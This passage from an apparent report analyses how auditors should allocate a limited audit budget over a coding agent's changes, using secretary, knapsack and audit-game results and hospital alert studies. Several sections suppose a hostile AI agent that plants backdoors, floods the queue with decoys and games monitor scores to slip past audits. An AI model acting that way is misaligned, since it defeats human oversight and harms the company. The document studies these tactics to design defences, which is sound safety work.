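Assume for now that each score equals the harm the change would do, and that all scores lie between a known minimum L and a known maximum U. *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems* (Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose, 2008) solved this as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with items that arrive one at a time. The paper was about an advertiser buying ad slots. For an auditor, the bag is the budget, and every audit takes up the same space.

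Staff who read every change until the budget runs out can do U/L times worse than a clairvoyant auditor, because the first 50 changes might all score L and the next 50 might all score U. Under the better rule, staff who have used a fraction z of their budget read a change only if its score is at least

Ψ(z) = (L/e) · (eU/L)^z

or at least L, where the formula gives less than L. With L = 1 and U = 100, they read everything until they have used about 18% of the budget, which is nine audits out of 50. After that, the bar rises by about 12% with each audit:

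| Audits already used | Lowest score the staff will read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 32.6 |
| 49 | 89.4 |

Suppose the staff end the week having used a fraction Z of the budget.

1. The bar never falls, so every change they skipped scored below Ψ(Z). A clairvoyant auditor who spent the whole budget on those changes would catch less than B · Ψ(Z).
2. Every change they read scored at least as high as the bar at that moment. They therefore caught at least B times the area under the bar between 0 and Z.
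3. Once the bar has started to rise, that area is always Ψ(Z) / (1 + ln(U/L)). Dividing the first amount by the second gives a ratio of at most 1 + ln(U/L).

Changes that both auditors read only bring the ratio closer to 1. If the bar never started to rise, the staff read everything.

If the budget is treated as continuous, the ratio is about 5.6 for U/L = 100. It grows slowly with U/L, from 3.3 for U/L = 10 to 10.2 for U/L = 10,000. With 50 whole audits, the ratio for U/L = 100 is about 5.9.

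Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose also prove that no rule can do better, even with randomness. Their adversary sends B changes that score L, then B more that score slightly higher, and so on. It may stop at any level. An auditor who wants a ratio of c needs B/c audits at the lowest level and another (B/c) · ln(U/L) as the scores climb to U. The total can't exceed B, so c is at least 1 + ln(U/L). The harmonic number in the spend-or-save bounds came from the same kind of hedging.

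The rule uses no randomness, and its ratio holds even if the agent knows the rule and watches every audit, because the staff see each score before they decide. An earlier version of the paper, by Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, mentions an alternative that picks one fixed bar at random. That alternative's ratio is also logarithmic, but only on average, and the guarantee fails if the agent learns the bar.

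Without limits on the scores, there is no guarantee. If the staff have one audit and the first change scores 1, the next might score zero or a million, so they have no basis for deciding whether to audit the first change or wait.

The rule can also leave budget unused. In a simulated auction with a $1,000 budget, it earned about 40% of what an all-knowing bidder would have earned, compared with a guarantee of about 13%, but left $425 unspent. Letting it make any purchase that the remaining budget could sustain until the end almost doubled the profit, and never makes the result worse. Similarly, staff can read every remaining change once they have as many audits left as changes.

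### Changes in random order

The staff don't need to know L and U if changes arrive in random order. The simplest case is the secretary problem, in which a manager interviews applicants in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. An auditor with a single audit would let the first 37% of changes (1/e) pass without auditing any, note the highest score among them, and then audit the first change that scores higher.

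To see where 37% comes from, suppose the auditor skips the first fraction x of the changes. If the top-scoring change arrives at time t, after the skipped part, the auditor reaches it if the highest score before t fell in the skipped part, which has probability x/t. Averaging over all arrival times gives x · ln(1/x), which is largest at x = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e. With that choice of x, the auditor reads the top-scoring change about 37% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random pick from 1,000. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) explains that no rule can beat 1/e, and that if the changes arrive in the worst possible order, no rule can guarantee more than O(1/T) of the highest score.

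Robert Kleinberg extended this to many picks in 2005:

1. Divide the sequence into two halves, and apply the whole method to the first half with half the budget.
2. Find the score that ranks (B/2)th in the first half, and use it as the bar.
3. In the second half, read every change that clears the bar until the budget is gone.

The bar is slightly off, because the first half rarely contains exactly half of the top scores. With 50 audits, it typically contains 25 of the top 50, give or take three or four. With B audits, the error is of order √B, so the rule loses a share of order 1/√B of what a clairvoyant auditor would catch. Kleinberg proved that no rule's loss can shrink faster as B grows.

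*New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* puts his guaranteed share at 1 − 5/√B, which is 90% for 2,500 audits but only 29% for 50. With 50 audits, the staff would get a better guarantee from a simpler rule that Babaioff and colleagues describe. Under this rule, the staff skip the first 37% of changes and list the 50 highest scores among them. They then read each later change that beats the lowest score on the list, and cross off that lowest score each time. This guarantees at least 37% for any budget.

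### Decoys

Random order is a fair assumption for honest mistakes, but a hostile agent decides when to submit its work. Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that one large value at the start defeats the classic rule. An agent could start the week by submitting a harmless change that scores 100. The auditor skips it, as the rule requires, and then waits for a higher score, but no later change gets one.

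An agent needs a few more decoys to defeat Kleinberg's rule. The rule only picks changes that score among the B highest so far, so if the agent opens with 50 harmless changes that outscore everything else, the staff will read nothing after them. If the sequence is long enough, they usually skip the decoys too. Under the rising-bar rule, every harmless decoy that clears the bar wastes an audit and raises the bar for the rest of the week.

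Bradac and colleagues therefore mix "green" items, which arrive at random times, with "red" items, whose arrival times an adversary chooses. The adversary also sets the values of all the items, and the algorithm can't see the colours. They call this the Byzantine secretary problem, after a computing term for components that may behave arbitrarily.

The benchmark is the best set of green items, excluding the most valuable one. That item is left out because the adversary can hide it among red items of steadily increasing value, where no algorithm can tell it apart. Bradac and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the benchmark, using a budget of picks that needs to grow only as a power of log n, where n is the number of items.

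For a single pick, they showed that some algorithm must exist that gets at least the second-best green value with a probability of order 1/(log n)². Argue, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs*, constructed one that achieves order 1/log n. It starts with the values from the first quarter of the sequence as a list of possible bars, and splits the rest into intervals:

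1. In each interval, it uses the median of the remaining list as the bar.
2. If an item clears the bar, the algorithm picks it and removes the bar and everything below it from the list. If nothing does, it removes the higher values.
3. The list halves each time, so it is empty after about log n intervals. If the second-best green value was on the list, the algorithm has by then picked something at least as good.

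This search needs a high value in every interval. If the adversary leaves an interval without one, ordinary secretary rules running alongside the search can succeed. The full procedure selects at most about log n items and then keeps one at random, which accounts for the 1/log n factor. An auditor with enough budget could keep them all.

Argue and colleagues also show that decoys need not lower the green total much when the budget is large and the value is spread over many items. Their algorithm needs only a very rough estimate of the best possible green total, and the fraction of that total it loses is little more than the fraction of items that are red. If 10% of the items are red, it gets almost 90% of that total.

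Kesselheim and Molinaro (2020), in *Knapsack Secretary with Bursty Adversary*, assume that the adversary's items come in bursts. Their algorithm limits how many items it picks in any short window, so a burst can waste only part of the budget. It also limits how many items from one window can influence the bar, because otherwise a burst of slightly better decoys could keep it from picking anything later. If the bursts touch Γ windows, the loss is a share of roughly Γ/B, ignoring logarithms. The theorem is meant for huge budgets, though. With B = 50 audits, one of the limits, 601 · ln B items per window, is about 2,350. The staff could still borrow the idea by capping the number of audits per day.

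These guarantees fit auditing poorly because they count only green items. They can't count red items, since the adversary could make all the green items worthless and arrange the red ones in the worst possible order. But an auditor who fears a hostile agent wants to catch what the agent placed, and a rule could satisfy all of these theorems without ever leading the staff to a planted violation.

The theorems are more useful when several agents share a review queue and only one is hostile, because they then bound how much its decoys can keep the staff from catching the other agents' mistakes. To catch the hostile agent itself, the staff need either the rising bar, which depends on accurate scores, or random checks, which don't use scores.

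### High scores and real harm

The rising bar guarantees a share of the total score, which is worth only as much as the scores are. Suppose every score is within a factor κ of the true harm. The staff may then catch κ times less harm than the scores suggest, and a clairvoyant auditor may catch κ times more, so the guaranteed ratio becomes

κ² · (1 + ln(U/L))

For U/L = 100 and κ = 2, that is about 22, which is worse than the 20 that the company can guarantee with random checks. Scores that are wrong by a factor of two will usually do better than this in practice, but the staff can't rely on that if the agent influences where the errors occur.

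A hostile agent needs only one scoring error, on the change that carries its violation. Once the staff have used 30 audits, the agent knows they will skip anything scoring below 10.6. If it can get a harmful change scored at 10, the staff have no chance of catching it.

Scores do help against a hostile agent if it cannot do harm without raising them. Suppose a backdoor has to change the code that handles logins, and only 200 of the week's 1,000 changes touch that code. The staff can draw their 50 audits at random from those 200, which gives them a 25% chance of catching the backdoor instead of 5%. That is the best possible guarantee if the 200 changes otherwise look alike, by the same argument as before. The agent could respond by making harmless changes to the login code, and if that brought the total number of login changes to 400, the chance would fall to 12.5%. If the staff are wrong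 and a backdoor can go somewhere else, the agent can put it there and they have no chance of catching it.

### Splitting the budget

The staff can protect themselves against bad scores by spending a share ρ of the budget on changes drawn at random from all 1,000. Each change then has at least a ρB/T chance of being audited, whatever its score. On average, the staff catch at least that share of the total harm, so their ratio against a clairvoyant auditor is at most T/(ρB).

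The other (1 − ρ)B audits follow the scores. The most harmful (1 − ρ)B changes contain at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the harm in the top B. So if the scores are accurate, a rule with ratio c still guarantees a ratio of c/(1 − ρ) with this smaller budget. An even split with the rising bar guarantees the company a ratio of about 11 if the scores are accurate and 40 if they are worthless. Random checks alone guarantee 20 in both cases, while the rising bar alone guarantees 5.6 with accurate scores and nothing with worthless ones.

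For example, suppose 50 changes contain honest mistakes that do equal harm, and the monitor correctly gives them the 50 highest scores. The agent has also planted a backdoor in a change with a very low score. On Friday, the staff read some of the top-scoring changes and draw the rest of their audits from everything they haven't read:

| Audits guided by score | Random audits | Honest mistakes caught on average | Chance of catching the backdoor |
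|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | 40.1 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 25 | 25.6 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 40 | 11.6 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 5.0% |

Moving ten audits from the top of the ranking to the random draw lets through nearly ten more honest mistakes and adds about one percentage point to the chance of catching the backdoor. This reduces the average harm only if the backdoor would do roughly 1,000 times as much harm as an honest mistake. That ratio is plausible for a backdoor into the company's servers, but not for most bugs.

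When there are fewer mistakes to find, catching them reduces the chance of catching the backdoor by much less. If only ten changes contained mistakes, ten score-guided audits would catch them all, and the other 40 audits, chosen at random, would still give a 4% chance of catching the backdoor.

The budgets for score-guided and random audits have to stay separate. If the agent submits 25 harmless changes with top scores, it can waste 25 score-guided audits, but it should not be able to use up the random ones.

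### Algorithms with untrusted predictions

Computer scientists study a similar trade-off in learning-augmented algorithms, which use predictions that may be wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) lists three properties such an algorithm should have. Consistency means it does almost as well as possible when the predictions are perfect, and robustness means it stays close to the usual worst-case guarantee even when the predictions are arbitrarily bad. Smoothness means its results get worse only gradually as prediction errors grow.

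The result closest to a split budget is in *Constrained Online Selection with Predictions* (Beyhaghi, He and Musco, 2026), which considers a knapsack problem where items arrive in random order and one item may fill the whole knapsack. If an algorithm gets at least a share 1 − δ of the best total when the predictions are perfect, it can guarantee at most a share δ when they are wrong. An algorithm that ignores the predictions with probability δ and otherwise follows them achieves this tradeoff up to a constant factor.

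Against several violations, splitting the budget between random audits and audits of the top scores is safer than tossing a fair coin to choose between them. Suppose the agent hides 50 violations among the low scores. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to use all 50 audits at random or all on the top scores, the chance of catching at least one violation is 46%. With 25 audits of each kind, the chance is 73%, although both approaches catch the same number on average.

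Beyhaghi and colleagues avoid this harsh trade-off when the bag can hold fractions of items or when the only limit is the number of picks. Their algorithm uses the predictions until one is off by more than about 76%, then switches to a method that ignores them. It gets at least 13% of the best total however bad the predictions are, and at least 82% if every prediction is within 10% of the truth.

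An auditor can't copy this method, because it relies on seeing an item's true value before deciding whether to take it. The staff learn how harmful a change is only by reading it. If the agent disguises a violation so that it gets a low score, the staff will see the error that should trigger the switch only if a random check finds it.

Relying on predictions weakens the worst-case guarantee even when true values are visible. When an algorithm must pick one item from a sequence in random order, the classic rule, which uses no predictions, guarantees 37% of the highest value. *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order* (Karisani, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses predictions and guarantees 22% when they are bad. The paper also cites a proof that no algorithm can guarantee more than about 33% if it always picks the highest value when the predictions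 are perfect.

Sometimes one predicted number is enough. *Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack with Succinct Predictions* (Daneshvaramoli, Karisani and colleagues, 2024) uses a prediction of the lowest value that someone who knew every value in advance would accept. The company could estimate this cutoff from previous weeks. But if it read every change at or above the cutoff, changes exactly at the cutoff could use up the budget before better ones arrived.

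One of their algorithms therefore reserves half the capacity for values above the cutoff. If the cutoff is correct and the algorithm can take fractions of items, the ratio is at most 2, whatever the range of values. To guard against a wrong cutoff, they mix such an algorithm with one that ignores the prediction, such as the rising bar. The mixture protects only against a wrong prediction of which scores will arrive. If the scores themselves are wrong, the staff still need random checks.

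A sharp cutoff also lacks smoothness. If the staff read the outputs with the top 25 scores, a violation ranked 26th is hardly more likely to be audited than one ranked last. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* notes that in some problems, every algorithm that best balances consistency and robustness is brittle in this way. The staff could soften the cutoff by letting the chance of an audit rise gradually with the score.

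*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) suggests a way to choose the split. Its algorithm takes the most robust actions that still keep a promised level of performance if the predictions are right, rather than mixing two rules in a fixed proportion. The staff could likewise decide how many honest mistakes they need to catch in a week when the scores are accurate, set aside just enough score-guided audits for that, and draw the rest at random.

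## What changes when the auditor announces a policy and can punish?

Random checks protect the staff even if they know nothing about what the agent wants. If the staff have some idea of what the agent would gain from each violation, they can plan for its likely choice. Audit games combine this planning with punishment for caught violations, which can also influence the agent's choice.

### The audit game

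In the game that Blocki and colleagues defined in 2013, an auditor has several targets, such as accesses to patients' records, and can audit only one:

1. The auditor announces how likely it is to audit each target, and sets a punishment x between 0 and 1.
2. The adversary attacks whichever target gives it the highest payoff on average.
3. The auditor draws a target at random, using the announced probabilities. If the adversary attacked that target, it loses x.

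Setting a punishment of x lowers the auditor's utility by c·x, for some fixed c, whether or not the auditor catches anyone, because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. The same x applies to every target, whereas the penalty in von Stengel's inspection games grows in proportion to the violator's gain.

Suppose a coding agent will hide one violation in change A or change B, and the staff can read only one of the two changes. The agent gains 1 from an uncaught violation in A, 3 from one in B, and nothing from a caught violation. The staff read A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p.

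- Without punishment, the agent averages 1 − p from A and 3p from B. These are equal at p = 1/4, so the staff read A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, and the agent gets 0.75 from either.
- With a punishment of 1, the agent averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from A and 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 from B. These are equal at p = 1/3, and the agent gets 1/3 from either.

In both cases, any other p would let the agent gain more from one of the changes. The punishment shifts some audits from B to A. If the staff still read B 75% of the time, the agent would gain nothing on average from B but 0.5 from A.

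Punishment helps the company much less than it hurts the agent. Suppose the company loses whatever the agent gains from an uncaught violation and loses nothing from a caught one. Its average loss is 0.75 without punishment and 0.67 with the full punishment of 1, provided the agent then chooses A. The full punishment is so worth having only if the company loses less than about 0.08 by having it. To make honesty as attractive as cheating, the staff would need a punishment of √3, or about 1.73, which is above the limit in this example.

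### Public methods and secret draws

Blocki and colleagues have the auditor announce its policy because the adversary may learn it anyway by watching. They compare this to cryptography, where a good cipher protects a message even if everyone knows how it works, provided the key stays secret. An auditor can likewise publish its audit probabilities, as long as it hides the random draw.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, used a simulation to compare a firm that knows which of its reports will be checked with one that knows only how they will be chosen. The firm reported a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checked four rounds chosen at random. A firm that knew the four rounds reported honestly in those and overstated its figure by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it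 in 30 runs. When the firm knew only that four rounds would be chosen at random, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, whether it overstated every figure or guessed four rounds in which to be honest. The guessing firm would have escaped only if it had guessed all four correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. The simulated firms followed fixed rules, so the results don't show what a firm would do if it weighed the risks.

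Announcing the audit probabilities often leaves the auditor no worse off. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies similar games without a choice of punishment. It shows that the best policy to announce is also a best policy against an adversary that can't observe it, provided that a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. This condition holds when each audit covers a single output.

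A punishment can change the adversary's choice only if the adversary knows about it. Punishing also costs the auditor money, so an auditor that kept the punishment x secret would have no reason to set x above zero.

Hiding the audit rate can also weaken deterrence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that people respond to the rate they expect. If people underestimate the rate, the same number of audits deters them less. Secrecy would help if they overestimated it, but an auditor can't count on that.

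### Choosing the audits and the punishment together

If the punishment is fixed in advance, the best probabilities are easy to find. For each target, the auditor finds the probabilities that are best for the auditor among those that make that target the adversary's best choice. This is a linear program, which can be solved quickly. The auditor then keeps the best result across all targets.

Choosing the punishment at the same time is harder, because the adversary's payoff then depends on x multiplied by a probability. Many fast methods need a convex problem, in which any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. In the two-change example, the plans under which B is at least as good for the agent as A don't have this property. They include reading B 75% of the time with no punishment, and reading it 67% of the time with a punishment of 1. Halfway between these plans, the staff read B about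 71% of the time with a punishment of 0.5. The agent then gets 0.56 from A and 0.52 from B, so the halfway plan isn't allowed.

The auditor's best payoff can also rise and fall several times as the punishment increases, so a search that only moves toward higher payoffs may stop before finding the highest one. Trying many evenly spaced punishments gives a rough answer, but a precise one can require an enormous number of trials if punishing greatly reduces the auditor's payoff.

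Blocki and colleagues found a faster method:

1. Suppose again that the adversary will attack a particular target, and sort the others by what it would gain from each without an audit.
2. Targets worth less to the adversary than its expected payoff need no audits. Each of the others needs just enough to make the adversary indifferent. The auditor therefore only has to try each possible cutoff in the sorted list.
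3. For each cutoff, the probabilities must add up to 1. This fixes all of them once x is known, so the auditor's payoff depends on x alone.
4. Find the values of x where the payoff stops rising or falling, check them and the ends of the allowed range, and keep the best.

In the two-change example, the company's loss when the agent chooses A is

(3 + x) / (4 + 2x) + c·x

This is smallest at x = 0.5 for c = 0.08, and at x = √5 − 2, or about 0.24, for c = 0.1. A computer can't write out all the digits of √5, so in general the method can only approximate the best plan. For n targets and K-bit inputs, it takes time of order n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε) to get within ε of the best payoff for one assumed target. Each further digit of accuracy adds a fixed amount of time.

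### Auditors with different skills

A real company has several reviewers, and not all of them can judge every change. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to this case, with each reviewer able to audit one target from those they are able to check.

The method relies on the fact that the audit probabilities of a group of targets can't add up to more than the number of reviewers who can check at least one of them. For example, if only one reviewer understands cryptography and three of the day's changes require it, the probabilities for those three changes can add up to at most 1, however many other reviewers are free. If a plan satisfies this limit for every group of targets, the auditor can always turn it into a random assignment of reviewers to targets.

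The number of limits can grow exponentially when reviewers' skills overlap in complicated ways. It stays manageable if there are few kinds of target, or if the overlaps are simple, such as when each manager audits only their own staff. In a test with 200 targets and 100 reviewers, replacing the full table of assignments with these limits cut the computing time from 234 minutes to 81 minutes.

In the 2014 paper, the auditor can also set a separate punishment for each target. The best plan sets no punishment for the target where the auditor expects an attack, because the punishments are meant to steer the adversary away from the other targets.

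Choosing the best audit rates can be much harder when people can cheat in more than one way. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a firm that sets an audit rate for each item an applicant might fake, such as income or savings. An applicant who could fake either item stays honest only if the firm audits both often enough. Auditing just one may deter nobody, so the firm has to find the right combinations. When the total amount of auditing has a hard limit and applicants differ in what they can fake, choosing the best rates is NP-hard, which means no fast method can solve every case unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. A fast method does exist if the firm pays for each audit and has no limit on the total.

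### Fewer audits and heavier penalties

An agent that weighs its average gains and losses responds to the chance of getting caught multiplied by what it would lose, so a 5% chance of losing 20 deters it as much as a 10% chance of losing 10. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that an auditor with a heavier penalty can audit proportionally less without changing how agents behave.

This makes heavy penalties attractive, but audits sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose there are 1,000 honest people, and 2% of audits of honest people end in a false accusation. A 5% audit rate punishes one of them with a loss of 20, while a 10% rate punishes two with a loss of 10 each. If doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm, the second policy does less harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and as few audits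 as possible, whereas a planner who counts the harm would audit more and punish less.

All of this assumes that the audited party cares about the penalty, which is uncertain for an AI system.

### When small errors matter

The original audit game assumes that an adversary with several equally good targets attacks the one that is best for the auditor. With a punishment of 1, the agent is indifferent between A and B, but the company loses 0.67 on average if the agent chooses A and 1 if it chooses B. The agent will choose B if the staff's estimate of its gain is even slightly wrong, for example if B is really worth 3.01 to it. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) proves that small changes in an attacker's payoffs can cause large losses in this way.

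The staff can protect themselves here by moving one percentage point of audit probability from A to B. This adds only 0.01 to the company's expected loss, and the agent will then choose A as long as B is worth less than about 3.19 to it. But Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that such an adjustment isn't always possible when restrictions limit which resources can cover which targets. The payoff the usual solution predicts for the defender may then be far higher than the defender can guarantee.

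### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* makes the opposite assumption about ties, that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Each agent claims a type, such as an income bracket on a benefits application, and in an equilibrium no agent can do better by changing its own claim.

A false claim earns the payment for the claimed type, minus the audit probability times the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the liar's true type, so the best available lie is worth the same to everyone. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than that and lie if it is lower.

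In the paper's example, half the agents are low types, who receive 1 if they are honest, and half are high types, who receive 2. The penalty for a false high claim is 4, and each audit costs the auditor 1. If the probability of an audit is p, a low type who claims to be high gets 2 − 4p on average, so low types do better by lying when p is below 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875 per agent. At exactly 25%, low types are indifferent, and if they all lie, the payoff is only 0.25. There is no best policy, because the auditor does slightly better the closer p gets to 25% from above, but can do much worse if p reaches 25%. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps p slightly above the threshold.

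Auditing until everyone is honest isn't always worthwhile. In the paper's simulations, if most agents really are of the highest type, the auditor does better by letting everyone claim to be that type than by auditing to catch the few liars.

A limited budget creates another problem, because each liar makes lying safer for the others. Take 1,000 agents with the same payments and penalty, and an auditor who spends the whole budget on high claims:

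| Audits | Chance of an audit if only the 500 high types claim to be high | Chance of an audit if everyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 200 | 40% | 20% |
| 300 | 60% | 30% |

Low types gain by lying whenever the chance of an audit is below 25%. With 100 audits, they lie. With 300, they are honest. With 200, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be high, because the extra claims lower the chance of an audit below 25%. An auditor who expects the agents to settle on honesty would consider 125 audits enough, but it takes more than 250 to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone claims to be high.

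In general, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium as long as the budget is no larger than

number of agents × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for a false highest claim

With 50 audits for 1,000 agents, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the difference between the two payments. With a smaller penalty, audits can still recover some money.

### Fixed and adaptive policies

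Under a fixed policy, the auditor announces an audit probability for each type of claim. An adaptive policy lets these probabilities depend on how many agents claim each type. The budget result requires an adaptive policy, because an auditor that reserves audits for one type might receive too few claims of that type to use them.

If the auditor can run as many audits as it likes, and penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments from one type to the next, an adaptive policy has no advantage over a fixed one. Agents care only about the audit probabilities they end up facing, so an adaptive policy can't create equilibria that a fixed one couldn't. It can rule out bad equilibria, but a fixed policy can do that almost as well by leaving a small margin.

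The adaptive policy rules out bad equilibria through a threat. The auditor chooses the pattern of claims it wants and sets audit probabilities that make this pattern stable. If it sees any other pattern, it audits everyone or no one, whichever gives some agents a reason to change their claims.

This works because the paper assumes a continuous population, in which honest claims always match the true mix of types exactly. The mix in a real population varies by chance. If 1,000 agents are each equally likely to be high or low, exactly 500 will be high only about 2.5% of the time, so honest agents would set off the threat almost every time. The paper lists finite numbers of agents as an open problem, along with audits that make mistakes and more complicated penalties. If an audit recognised only half of the false claims it checked, the auditor would need to audit twice as often for the same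 deterrence, even before counting false accusations.

### Learning without knowing the mix

The auditor may not know how many agents of each type there are, and the mix may change over time. The paper's online version runs for T rounds. In each round, the auditor announces its audit probabilities, the agents settle on the worst equilibrium, and the auditor sees only its own total payoff.

The auditor can still do well because the policies worth trying don't depend on the mix of types. With m types, there are about 2m² of these policies. A standard bandit algorithm, EXP3, tries them at random and gradually favours those with the highest rewards so far. Each policy needs a small margin to avoid a bad tie. The algorithm halves this margin every round, so the total loss from the margins stays bounded however many rounds there are.

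For n agents, m types and T rounds, the regret against the best fixed policy is of order n√(T m² log m), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. But learning can be slow. With ten types, and ignoring constants, the bound on regret per agent falls below 1 per round only after about 230 rounds, which is more than four years if each round lasts a week. The result doesn't cover a fixed budget, because it assumes that the auditor pays for each audit. It also assumes that agents respond only to the current round, so none of them behaves well for a while to mislead the auditor.

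### Two meanings of "worst case"

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes that each agent maximizes its own utility, and it assumes the worst only about which equilibrium the agents choose. In competitive analysis, by contrast, the adversary's only aim is to make the auditor's ratio as bad as possible.

The two assumptions can lead to very different policies. Return to changes A and B, without punishment, and suppose the agent still gains 1 from A and 3 from B, but an uncaught violation costs the company 10 in A and 3 in B. The table compares three ways to divide one audit between them:

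| Chance of reading A and B | Average loss if the agent seeks its own gain | Average loss if the agent seeks to do the most harm | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 25% and just under 75% | 0.75 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 77% and 23% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |

The first policy comes from solving an audit game. It gives the agent a slightly better payoff from B, where a violation does less harm, and works well if the staff are right about what the agent wants. If the agent wants to do damage, it chooses A, and the company loses ten times as much. The second policy keeps the average loss to 2.3 whatever the agent wants. The third has the best competitive ratio but still allows an average loss of 5, because the ratio measures the share of harm the auditor catches and counts a missed violation in A the same as one in B.

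## How have audit policies performed on real alert data?

Researchers have tested audit games on logs of real alerts, mostly from a hospital that checks whether staff open patients' records without good reason. The logs show how many alerts arrive and how much that number varies, but not who the violators are, so the researchers simulate the attacks and choose the payoffs themselves. Their results show which policy does best if attackers behave as modeled, but not whether a policy would deter a real person.

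### Which alerts to read first

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses 28 workdays of logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The hospital's system raises more than 30,000 alerts each workday, but the experiment covers only seven types, which together account for about 421 alerts a day. An alert might mean that the employee and the patient share a last name or live within half a mile of each other.

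The auditor caps the number of audits for each alert type, draws an order of types at random, and audits alerts in that order until the budget runs out. In a small artificial test with about 19 alerts and a budget of 8 audits, the best policy capped the four types at 3, 3, 2 and 2 audits and chose at random among four orders. Finding the best caps is NP-hard even if the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues use a search that finds good caps, but not necessarily the best ones.

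The simulated attackers are 50 employees who can each open the records of any of 50 patients. They are oblivious adversaries because they act before the day's alerts arrive. They gain between 10 and 27 from an undetected violation, depending on the alert type, and lose 15 if caught. Each attempt also reduces their payoff by 1.

With budgets of 10 to 100 audits, the game-based policy had lower losses than three simpler ones, which used random orders, random caps, or a fixed order that put the most damaging alert types first. The fixed order tended to do very badly because attackers could predict which alerts the auditor would not reach. With budgets of 10 to 250, the game-based policy also did best on 1,000 credit card applications with about 494 alerts.

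At 90 audits a day, or 21% of the hospital's alerts, all 50 simulated employees stayed honest, but 90 is not a reliable estimate of how many audits a hospital needs. With these payoffs, deterring a violation takes an audit probability of 36% to 62%, depending on the type. Covering all seven types at those rates would take about 180 audits on an average day. Fewer were enough in the simulation, probably because the sampled employees could trigger only some types, and because a fixed number of audits covers a larger share of the alerts on quiet days.

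With a budget of 20 audits, the policy never checked four of the seven alert types, including the three most common. An attacker who wanted one of those records for a reason the model didn't account for could open it without risking an audit.

### Attackers that learn

The 2018 policy plans for a single day, but real attackers can come back. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, three of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, assume an adaptive attacker. It also sees all the waiting alerts, and it chooses new attacks every half hour. Tong and colleagues find a policy against it by training both sides:

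1. Start with a few simple policies for each side, and calculate the best random mixture of them for each.
2. Train one neural network to find the best attack against the auditor's mixture, and another to find the best defence against the attacker's.
3. Add the new policies to the lists, and repeat until neither side gains much. This took fewer than 15 rounds.

One test used about 285,000 card transactions, of which fewer than 0.2% were fraudulent. The fraud detector raised about 96 false alarms per half hour, and the auditor could check 10 to 30 alerts. The trained policy typically reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives. The 2018 policy sometimes did worse than dividing the audits evenly among the alert types. It beat the trained policy by 8% to 13% against a cruder attacker that always chose the most valuable attacks. But with a large budget, a cleverer attacker could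 raise its losses by nearly 18%.

The other test used real intrusion-detection software on a laboratory network, where ten computers simulated ordinary users and five launched attacks. To simulate a larger network, Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alarms by 100, to about 91,800 per half hour. The auditor could check 500 to 1,500 alerts, or 0.5% to 1.6% of the total. The trained policy did about 50% better than an even split, and the software's built-in priorities did worst. The 2018 policy was too slow to run on a problem this large.

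Such low audit rates can work because many attacks raise a lot of alerts, and checking any one of them is assumed to expose the attack. One brute-force attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that had 7,200 false alarms. Ten random audits of that type would catch it 79% of the time. A web attack raised only six alerts, among 1,600 false alarms, and even 100 audits would catch it only 32% of the time. A planted flaw in a single code change is more like the web attack, or even harder to find.

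The attackers in these tests were trained by the same method as the policy's opponents. A better attacker might do more damage, so the measured losses are not worst-case guarantees.

### How a warning can deter without an audit

Hospitals usually audit access to a record after an employee has opened it. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds a possible warning before the record opens. When a request raises an alert, the system can tell the employee that the access may be investigated, and the employee can then continue or quit. The auditor checks a selection of alerts at the end of the day.

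For each alert, the auditor chooses the probability of each combination of warning or not warning and auditing or not auditing. The paper's payoffs for one alert type show why this helps. An attacker gains 400 from a missed violation and loses 2,000 from a caught one, while the hospital loses 400 from a missed violation and gains 100 from a caught one.

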